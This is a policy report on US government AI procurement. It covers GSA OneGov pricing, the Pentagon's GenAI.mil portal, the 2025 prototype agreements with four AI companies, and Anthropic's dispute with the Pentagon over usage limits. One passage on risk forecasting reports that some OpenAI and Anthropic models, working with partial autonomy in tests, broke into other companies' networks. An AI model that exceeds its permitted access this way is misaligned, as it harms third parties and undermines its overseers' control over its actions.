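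### What happened at renewal

OpenAI was the first to replace its introductory price. From October 1, 2026, agencies pay by the token, a short piece of text used to measure how much a model reads and writes. GSA negotiated a 50% discount for 27 months, with no access fee or minimum order, and opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments. GSA said the agreement includes its AI terms and conditions to help protect government data, but did not list those terms in the announcement. They could matter more for control than the discount does, because GSA had spent much of the year revising a clause on what suppliers may restrict.

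Anthropic extended its offer by a month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*) and then also moved to charging by use. Its discount is 40%, again with no minimum purchase. GSA announced the new agreement, which gives Claude a wider role in government, on October 27, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court over the company's exclusion from military systems.

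Google has extended its introductory price for Gemini twice, first to November 15 and then to the end of February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Carahsoft's terms require agencies to renew at a per-user price once the promotion ends, but Google has not announced that price.

Paying by use suits an agency whose staff rarely open a chatbot, since the agency no longer has to buy a subscription for each of them. But it also makes the bill harder to predict. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites a complaint by the research firm Gartner that suppliers are not open about how they count and charge for tokens. An analyst at Forrester, another research firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

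### A bargain or a way to create dependence?

GSA argues that the offers let agencies try a new technology before committing to a long purchasing process. An agency could compare the products of four rival companies for less than three dollars. GSA estimates that OneGov's AI agreements saved about $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees whose access they expanded. Laura Stanton, then running GSA's purchasing arm, defended the program in August 2026, arguing that the government wastes its bargaining power when each agency buys separately.

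The savings figure calls for caution because GSA published it without saying what price it used for comparison. If it used the companies' normal prices, the total includes savings on products that many agencies would never have bought at full price. The total also counts employees who have access, some of whom may never have used the tools.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the real costs come later. She argues in a paper, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), that the introductory price makes a purchase seem low-risk, but that by renewal the agency has built its work around the tool and lost bargaining power. Federal purchasing rules already warn agencies about suppliers that bid below cost to win an initial contract.

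Tillipman distinguished habit from technical lock-in. An agency may be able to export its files and switch to another model, but its staff have saved projects, learned which instructions work and arranged their routines around one product. She said she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her own projects. Staff may also keep using AI tools after an agency withdraws them. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization had not approved.

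GSA rejects the charge of lock-in, saying on its catalog page that agencies remain free to choose among products and must still follow the normal ordering rules, including getting quotes. But those rules protect an agency only if it is willing to change suppliers. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected companies to base renewal prices on agencies' usage during the promotion. That could make prices more transparent, but companies would also see from the usage data which customers would find it hardest to leave.

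The first renewals partly support each side. Agencies that paid almost nothing in 2025 must now pay more than a token price for ChatGPT and Claude, as Tillipman predicted. But they received large discounts and did not have to commit to any spending, so they can cut their use or leave without breaking a contract. Google's decision to keep charging $0.47 suggests that competition is still holding prices down. A percentage discount still protects agencies less than a fixed price would, because the company can raise the list price unless the agreement forbids it.

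Dependence on chatbots in general seems a greater concern than dependence on any one supplier. Several similar products are on sale, so an agency can threaten to leave OpenAI for Google. It will find it much harder to go back to working without AI, and the companies know that. Deeper technical integration, however, makes it harder to switch suppliers. An official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that more than six months after the Pentagon decided to exclude Anthropic, it had moved only about 90% of its classified work off Claude.

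### GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal intended to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. It started with Gemini for Government. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, but they dropped the plan for Claude after the dispute over permitted uses.

Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini in the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on August 31, 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Pentagon press releases indicate both are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified information. OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, went through months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

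The Pentagon described ChatGPT Mil as a "familiar commercial experience" and "tailored to warfighter needs". Its main features, all of which exist in the commercial product, are chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular task). The Pentagon expected staff to use them for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave the example of filling out travel forms. The main difference therefore seems to be the approved hosting, though the Pentagon's description does not rule out changes to the model's training.

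A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department wants to avoid depending on one AI supplier. The portal can help, because the Pentagon decides which models appear on it and staff can switch between them without a new purchase. But for almost nine months, Gemini was the only product on it from the four companies. Many people learned to use AI at work through Google's product, and Tillipman had warned about this sort of habit.

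GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, had 80,000 users at its launch and 1.5 million by mid-June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By early July, the total was almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September, a senior official had reported more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is roughly two-thirds of the people the portal is meant to serve.

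These figures do not all measure the same thing. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, which is hard to reconcile with a total of almost 1.7 million two weeks later. It would mean that nearly everyone who had ever tried the portal used it every day. The figure of about half a million "power users" may be a better sign of regular use (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Some use is also compulsory. One official told Vincent that staff had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office.

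Another official thought the Pentagon should not oversell its progress. This person pays for Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems in general. The official also complained that GenAI.mil had no API (a connection through which other software can use a model), did not work inside their email inbox, and did not let them build agents. Other users may have been able to build agents, since a GenAI.mil team had trained sailors in Hawaii to do so that July.

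The missing features would make the portal more useful but its models harder to replace. Someone who only types questions into a chat window can switch from Gemini to ChatGPT in a minute. An office that has connected a model to its email and built agents that depend on the model's behavior has to retest all of that work before changing suppliers.

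## The four Pentagon prototype agreements of 2025

In 2025, months before the GenAI.mil portal began offering Pentagon staff finished products, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop military applications that the companies did not yet sell. OpenAI's 2026 deal for classified networks amended its prototype agreement, and Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out while negotiating a similar deal.

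### What the two sides announced

The first agreement, a $200 million award to OpenAI, appeared in the Pentagon's daily list of contract awards on June 16, 2025. Under it, OpenAI would develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains" ("enterprise" is the Pentagon's word for office work). A day later, DefenseScoop reported that a CDAO official had said more such partnerships were coming.

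OpenAI described the work in milder terms. It suggested that the Pentagon might use AI to improve health care for service members and their families, examine purchasing data and defend against cyberattacks. According to The American Bazaar's *DoD partners with OpenAI for a $200 million frontier AI pilot project* (2025), the word "warfighting" appeared in the Pentagon's announcement but not in OpenAI's. The agreement was the first project of OpenAI for Government, a program that also offered agencies custom models for national security "on a limited basis" and advance information about upcoming releases.

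Anthropic, Google and xAI followed on July 14. The U.S. Department of War's notice, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), describes the work of all three in identical words, nearly the same as those for OpenAI. It lists the third company as AIQ Phase LLC, evidently the entity through which xAI signed, because CDAO announced an award to xAI on the same day.

CDAO (2025) called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it would adapt technology already on the market before paying for something new. It wanted to use the companies' models and work with their experts to build "agentic AI workflows" for a variety of missions. It also expected the companies to learn what the military needs.

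The Pentagon also had access to AI outside these agreements. CDAO said that military commands could already use general-purpose models in an Army workspace that ran on software from Ask Sage. Other models worked inside the Pentagon's own data systems, such as the analytics platform Advana and Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military later used for targeting in Iran.

### How the text became public

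For more than a year, outsiders knew little about the agreements beyond these announcements. The news site The Intercept then sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages. It described the documents in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* on September 8, 2026.

The pages include the original agreements and later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions of them, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The public can therefore learn a good deal about what the companies promised at the start, but much less about what the Pentagon wanted after it had some experience with the models.

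There is also some doubt about which versions of the documents the government released. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and no page is marked as a draft. But according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that one version of OpenAI's 2026 amendment was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation, and later said it was not the final text. The correction did not concern the original 2025 agreements.

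### What the companies had to do

All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". That definition could cover almost anything an armed force does, so part of the job was to find uses worth pursuing.

Anthropic said it would work with the Pentagon to identify where frontier AI could help most, then develop working prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples from a particular field. For instance, a model trained only on public manuals might learn the abbreviations and layout of one command's readiness reports.

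All four contracts call for "iterative refinement" of the companies' models in areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". This presumably means that military users try a prototype and report what went wrong, the company adjusts it, and the users try it again.

It can be unclear who owns a fine-tuned model, because it combines the company's weights with what the model learned from the military's data. Trope notes that the Pentagon issued its supplement on intellectual property in AI programs in August 2025, a month after it signed the last of the four agreements. The terms The Intercept quotes do not settle who keeps a tuned model when an agreement ends.

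#### Sharing information in both directions

All four agreements include a clause on what information each side may share with the other. The Pentagon can give the companies briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, its plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets, which are test problems, usually with known answers, for measuring how well a model does a job.

In return, the companies provide access to their best language models and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. They also brief officials on how well their models perform, how other customers use them, and where they think the technology is heading. Some of these meetings are classified.

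The information may be worth more to a company than the payments. If the Navy gives it 500 real questions about spare parts, with the right answers, the company can see which ones its model gets wrong and try to fix the weakness. Briefings on future plans also help the company guess what the Pentagon will want to buy. The Pentagon learns about new models early and gets a chance to influence them, although the company still decides what to build.

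The clause also makes the companies advisers on a strategy from which they hope to profit. Google's agreement, for example, commits it to informing the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI. Google is unlikely to recommend that the Pentagon buy less AI, though its advice may well be good, since few people outside these companies know as much about the models.

None of the items listed in the clause would show a company how troops use its model in operations. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. He said he did not know. The military was using Claude through Palantir's software as well as under the prototype agreement, which made it even harder for Anthropic to follow what happened.

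#### Exercises, training and forecasts of risk

Engineers and policy experts from all four companies agreed to take part in tabletop exercises with the Pentagon. In these exercises, participants talk through an invented situation, such as a cyberattack during a crisis, and decide what they would do at each stage. They use no real weapons or networks, so the exercises are an inexpensive way to find disagreements between offices about who is in charge.

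The companies also agreed to train military staff through presentations and seminars on what their models can do. The parts of the contracts that The Intercept quotes contain little about how many people the companies must train or to what standard.

The last main task is "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The companies try to predict which dangers their next models could create and how an enemy might exploit them. According to the contracts, frontier AI companies are good at such forecasting and have a clear view of what is coming, so they can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

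#### Where the four agreements differ

All four agreements share much of their published wording, which suggests that CDAO worked from a template. CDAO and the companies were free to negotiate terms from scratch, but they seem to have done little of that for these tasks.

Google's agreement gives it the extra duties of briefing the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and leading several seminars on responsible AI. According to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet*, Google also brought different technology, including its own AI chips and Agentspace, a product for building and running AI agents. The other three companies mainly offered models and people.

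### How a prototype can lead to production

The Pentagon describes each award in its notices as a "fixed amount" agreement, meaning the government pays sums agreed in advance. If a prototype costs more than expected, the company normally covers the difference.

The notices give no performance target. The Pentagon's general guidance on other transactions gives officials broad discretion to decide whether a prototype has succeeded. A prototype can succeed by meeting the project's main technical goals, satisfying measures written into the agreement, or producing an unexpectedly good result that justifies production. An official can also declare one part of a project complete while the company keeps working on the rest.

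This decision allows the Pentagon to award the company production work without another competition, provided that it originally chose the company competitively. HigherGov, a service that republishes federal procurement data, lists both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements as awarded competitively through an open solicitation. Its records do not show how many companies applied or which ones lost.

Suppose CDAO decides that OpenAI's prototype for sorting intelligence reports has succeeded. It could give OpenAI a production contract to supply the tool to every command without having to let Google bid. The $200 million ceiling would not limit the new contract. The Pentagon could still compare OpenAI's prototype with those of the other three companies before deciding, which is one advantage of having signed four agreements.

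Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, below the $500 million threshold for notifying Congress in advance, although the combined ceiling was $800 million. The companies are rivals with competing products, which gave CDAO an ordinary reason to sign a separate agreement with each.

### Two million dollars out of 200 million

Most headlines gave the value of each agreement as $200 million. The Pentagon committed 1% of that when it made the awards.

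| Company | Award announced | Ceiling | Amount obligated (date of record) | End date in that record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 16, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,999 (March 2026) | June 15, 2027 |
| Anthropic | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 (August 2025) | July 14, 2027 |
| Google | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 (July 2025) | July 2026 (estimate) |
| xAI | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 (July 2025) | July 2026 (estimate) |

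The figures for Google and xAI come from the award notice, and the Pentagon may have committed more since. The figure for Anthropic, from HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, is only a month newer than the award. The notice's estimated completion dates may also be unreliable. It gave July 2026 for Anthropic too, but Anthropic's agreement runs for two years, and *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes all four as two-year contracts.

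OpenAI's record is the most informative. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* shows that the Pentagon extended the agreement by a year and raised the sum by one dollar, which may just be bookkeeping. It lists the agreement's full potential value as $1,999,999 and marks it as completely funded. The other $198 million looks more like room for future amendments, which the Pentagon does not have to sign, than money OpenAI can earn by finishing its work.

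The Pentagon last changed that record on March 31, 2026, a month after it extended OpenAI's agreement to classified networks. If the record is complete, the Pentagon expanded the project considerably without committing significant money to it. It may instead have paid for the classified work under another contract, or kept the sums out of public databases.

After the extension, with 1% of the ceiling committed, OpenAI's agreement looks much more like the Pentagon's other big technology contracts, many of which have a huge headline value, run for years and guarantee only a small part of the money. Breaking Defense (2025) initially described the agreement as different from those contracts, when it was due to end in about a year.

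Poulson found that U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, had a $3.5 million contract with OpenAI for training on AI platforms. That was more than the government had publicly committed under OpenAI's nominally $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for the whole military.

#### What the gap means for bargaining power

The Pentagon has committed about $2 million of each agreement's $200 million ceiling, so it can drop a company whose prototype disappoints and spend more on one that does well. A company that wants the remaining $198 million, or the production contract that could follow, has a reason to accommodate the Pentagon.

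But an offer of $200 million has a limited effect on companies of this size. Poulson cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $19 billion by March 2026. At the lower rate, Anthropic earned $2 million about every two hours. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million over two years, that would have been only about 1% of the company's revenue.

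The payments also seem small for the work. Two million dollars would pay for only a handful of AI engineers for a year, before counting computing costs, policy experts and staff with security clearances. The companies are probably covering part of the cost themselves, because they hope for larger contracts or consider the work important. A common objection to prototype agreements is that the government may overpay, but this is less of a concern at this stage. It could become a serious concern if the Pentagon came to depend on a tool and then had to negotiate the price of the production version with a single supplier.

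The Pentagon's dependence on Claude had more to do with use than with money. National security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations until the end of February 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Claude was widely available through Palantir's software, and the Pentagon also used Anthropic's technology under the prototype agreement to analyze imagery and other intelligence data, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

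The Pentagon had four suppliers under contract, but the same guide reports that in early March 2026 the department was not yet using any models except Anthropic's on classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called this a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. According to Vincent, he said that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model" and that this model could have fallen behind its rivals.

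Signing four agreements therefore did not give the Pentagon four real alternatives. To replace Claude quickly, it would have needed another model already installed on the same networks, connected to the same software and tested on the same tasks. The 2025 agreements could have paid for that preparation, but at $2 million each they paid for little of it.

### Were the models ready?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who had called NNSA's nuclear classifier security theater, thought the Pentagon was moving too fast with the four contracts. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she says that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon took. She concluded from the companies' published test results that the models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military systems.

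Khlaaf also pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of new equipment under realistic conditions. She took this as a sign that the department wanted to adopt AI without checks that had existed since the 1980s. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had justified the cut by saying it removed redundant work.

CDAO said the awards showed that the Pentagon could buy "at the speed of emerging technology", and it described the companies as leaders in research on the risks of AI as well as its benefits. The Pentagon can also defend the awards as prototype projects, which are supposed to find out whether something works. It paid for them from its budget for research, development, testing and evaluation, and it could not have tested the prototypes before they were built.

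This is a good answer for a tool that summarizes purchasing data on a trial basis, but a weaker one for a model already used on real intelligence, where mistakes can affect operations before the trial ends. The Pentagon could have tested the underlying models before the prototypes existed. It may have done some of this privately when it approved Claude for classified systems, but security approval mainly establishes that a system protects its data and does not establish that the model's answers are right.

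The contracts later included testing. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has a heading for the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of models for national security. The government redacted all the text under it, so outsiders cannot tell who does the testing, what score a model needs, or whether a poor result would prevent the model's use.

### Should companies forecast their own risks?

Khlaaf, who once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI, also objects to the risk-forecasting task. She told The Intercept that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the dangers of its own products, and that letting AI companies settle questions of risk on which lives depend is a "subversion of democratic processes." She thinks their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favored risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or a speculative threat to human existence. She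 would prefer independent assessments.

Khlaaf also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic were competent to help the military build safeguards. Both companies had recently disclosed that some of their models, while working with partial autonomy in tests, had broken into other companies' computer networks.

The Pentagon's reason for asking the companies is in the contracts. The companies see their new models months before anyone else, so they are well placed to warn officials about what is coming. Outside testers usually can't examine a model that early. The two disclosures can also count in the companies' favor, since the companies' reports made the break-ins public.

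Khlaaf's objection is strongest where a forecast affects a purchase. A company has little reason to hide that a rival country could use AI to write malware, and may gain from the warning if it sells a defense. It has much more reason to play down a fault in the model it hopes to supply next year. The contract wording quoted by The Intercept neither prevents the Pentagon from having someone else check a forecast nor requires it to. The office best placed to help had just been cut by half.

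### What the agreements allowed the military to do

The 2025 agreements had a broad purpose, and the Pentagon's notices expressly included warfighting. Most public information about the limits comes from the companies.

When OpenAI announced its award, it said that all uses had to be consistent with its usage policies. Those policies still banned weapons work and injuring people, as The American Bazaar pointed out. Taken literally, the ban excludes much of warfighting but allows planning, logistics, translation, some intelligence work and defense against cyberattacks.

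OpenAI's statement does not show that the Pentagon accepted the condition. A limit that a company announces binds the Pentagon only if it is in the contract or in a document that the contract adopts. Without such a term, OpenAI would have had to rely on the model's refusals, persuasion, or a threat to stop work.

There is better evidence that Anthropic's limits had contractual force. Trope describes Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon as one over "agreed-upon terms", which suggests that the Pentagon had accepted restrictions and then wanted to remove them. The Pentagon's 2026 demand to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" also suggests that it had accepted restrictions, because it would have had less need to ask for this if the contract already allowed it. It is less clear how much the 2025 agreement adopted of Anthropic's general policy for government customers, including its ban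 on weapons work.

Less is known about the Google and xAI agreements. Earlier in 2025 Google had dropped its pledge not to use its AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, so it had fewer public commitments to write into a contract. Google, xAI and Anthropic did not answer The Intercept's questions about the agreements.

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies AI in war, thinks the documents cast doubt on the limits the companies claim. She told The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI still said they had firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. She also said their engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

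The contradiction is less certain than Goodfriend suggests. An autonomous system can be a weapon that chooses its own targets or a drone that finds its own way to a supply depot, and a company could work on the second while refusing the first. The contracts also mention autonomous systems as an area in which the companies would refine their models, which is not quite the same as ordering them to build one. Goodfriend is right that the phrase gives the public no assurance, because it covers both kinds of system and lets the companies and the Pentagon decide which to pursue in each project.

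Both sides could accept this vagueness while the work consisted of small prototypes. In early 2026, when the Pentagon set out to extend the agreements across its classified networks, it wanted the law to be the only limit on how it used the models, but Anthropic insisted on its own written prohibitions.

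## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

Anthropic had few limits on military use left when the Pentagon told it to drop them. In January 2026, the usage policy for the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

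Anthropic had kept two bans throughout, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without any human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that the company already supported about 98 to 99% of potential uses, PPC Land reports.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced the two bans partly through safeguards in the model, but the court treated it as undisputed that the bans were purely contractual. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. The Pentagon does not seem to have minded the bans at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

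### The "any lawful use" memorandum

According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon changed its position in September 2025, when the two sides began discussing Claude's place on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon now wanted a clause letting the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two bans.

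On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand a policy for every supplier. In his memorandum on AI strategy, he committed the department to models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured".

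The order set no minimum contract value and did not distinguish between office software and targeting tools. It was less clear about existing agreements. A company could have argued that the order did not cover the 2025 prototype agreements, since they are not procurement contracts, but this would not have helped much because the Pentagon could decline to extend an agreement without the clause. In a March letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) said the memorandum had forced AI companies to renegotiate.

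Hegseth did not define "lawful" or say who would settle disagreements about it. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide first. Defense One (2026) interpreted the clause to mean that AI uses need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general, rather than a higher one for AI.

Hegseth also wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend. Anthropic was worried about imperfect alignment when models are used in weapons.

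### Three months of drafts

Amodei began exchanging emails and draft contract language with Under Secretary Emil Michael on December 4, 2025. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Michael asked in early December whether the military could use Claude to stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and that Amodei's answer outraged him.

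In a court declaration that appears to describe the same conversation, Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) describes the two sides' accounts as starkly different.

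On January 15, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the limits, based on how the models behave and fail. Michael replied at one point that the limits were "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Amodei was still trying to clear up misunderstandings in an email of February 15, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), where he suggested that the legal drafting had obscured some of what Anthropic meant.

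Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The Next Web reported that Michael's financial disclosures showed a holding in xAI, an Anthropic competitor.

### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on February 24. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said that many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. (OpenAI raised one within days: its chief executive asked Michael to rework the company's own new deal, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they agreed on more protection against surveillance.)

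Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the bans. The 1950 law lets the President direct private industry for national defense, for example by making a company fill government orders first. It is much less clear that the law could make a company give up a contract term or retrain a model.

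Amodei refused on February 26, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He promised a smooth handover if the Pentagon chose another supplier, with Claude available in the meantime on the terms Anthropic had proposed. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, which were also negotiating with the Pentagon, backed him in an open letter, according to Fortune (2026).

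Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Warren made the same objection. The threats are less contradictory than they claimed, because a military that depends on a product has good reason to fear that its supplier might withhold it. But a military with that fear would usually find a second supplier or end the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with Anthropic's departure. Fear of dependence does not explain a threat to cut Anthropic off from agencies that had no part in the dispute.

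### Where the last drafts failed

By late February the Pentagon was offering some language on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO says AI company 'cannot in good conscience accede'* (2026) reports that Anthropic said this language "made virtually no progress" on either issue. The company also said the supposed compromise came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards at will, according to the newsletter *Anthropic rejects latest Pentagon offer*. Amodei told Michael that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

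Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed partly over qualifiers in the Pentagon's drafts. The Decoder, citing *The Atlantic*, reports that the drafts had repeatedly softened the Pentagon's commitments with phrases such as "as appropriate". A promise to keep a human in control of a weapon "as appropriate" would let the Pentagon decide later that human control was not appropriate. On the morning of February 27, Anthropic learned that Hegseth's team was ready to remove those words.

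The talks broke down that afternoon over data about Americans. According to *The New York Times*, Michael wanted permission to collect and analyze unclassified commercial data in bulk, such as phone locations and web browsing records. Anthropic would let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has its own court, but it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data. Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was not on the call, but did not get to. Soon afterward Hegseth declared the talks over.

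Amodei later gave a similar account in a memo to staff. According to Dataconomy, he wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". If so, the two sides had found wording on autonomous weapons that both accepted, and the deal failed over a single phrase about surveillance. Amodei had an interest in presenting the dispute this way, since it makes surveillance look like the Pentagon's aim, but the newspaper's sources described the same sticking point.

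### The President's order and the exclusion

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before Hegseth's deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. But he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out.

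A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have covered even work unrelated to defense.

Civilian agencies lost access to Claude first. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it that day, and GSA suspended it on USAi, a platform that offers AI models to agencies. State Department staff were told to cancel all business with Anthropic and remove the company as a subcontractor. The Pentagon, whose complaint had started the dispute, kept using Claude, including extensively in the war with Iran, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

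On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Later that day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, in letters from Hegseth dated March 3. On March 5 Michael announced that there was no active negotiation. Axios reports that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been very close to a deal, but a source familiar with Hegseth's thinking said there was nothing to discuss unless the company accepted any lawful use.

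Hegseth's formal designation was narrower than his post. It barred Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, but contractors could still deal with the company for other purposes. A memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer, which the District Court dates to March 5 and Anthropic to March 6, gave all Pentagon components 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. Contractors got the same period, and officials had to write the ban into current and future contracts. The Pentagon also canceled Anthropic's prototype agreement.

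Courts have since disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful. A top Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion in early September, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon bases its position on the elected government's authority over the military. Hegseth wrote that the President and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a President who misuses AI but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

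Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he accepted that it could choose its suppliers. But the authority to command an army does not obviously include a right to buy a particular product on any terms it chooses, or to punish a company that declines to sell.

The Pentagon argues that the law is the right limit, but that limit is less reassuring where Congress has passed few specific laws. Senator Elissa Slotkin blamed the dispute on Congress's failure to set clear limits on AI in lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026).

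The main rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to Crowell & Moring. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon can therefore loosen an important limit without asking the company.

Another objection is that a supplier's limits amount to a veto, which could lead to deaths in an emergency. Michael wrote in the memorandum justifying the designation that Anthropic had sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain". But Anthropic could neither see nor block what the military did with Claude. If missiles were incoming, the contract would not physically stop an officer from using Claude, and the argument with Anthropic would come afterward.

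A contractual limit can still make people hesitate, especially if it is vague. Before the exclusion, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) nevertheless accepted that the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. This is the best evidence for the Pentagon's argument, but clearer limits would have dealt with much of the problem too.

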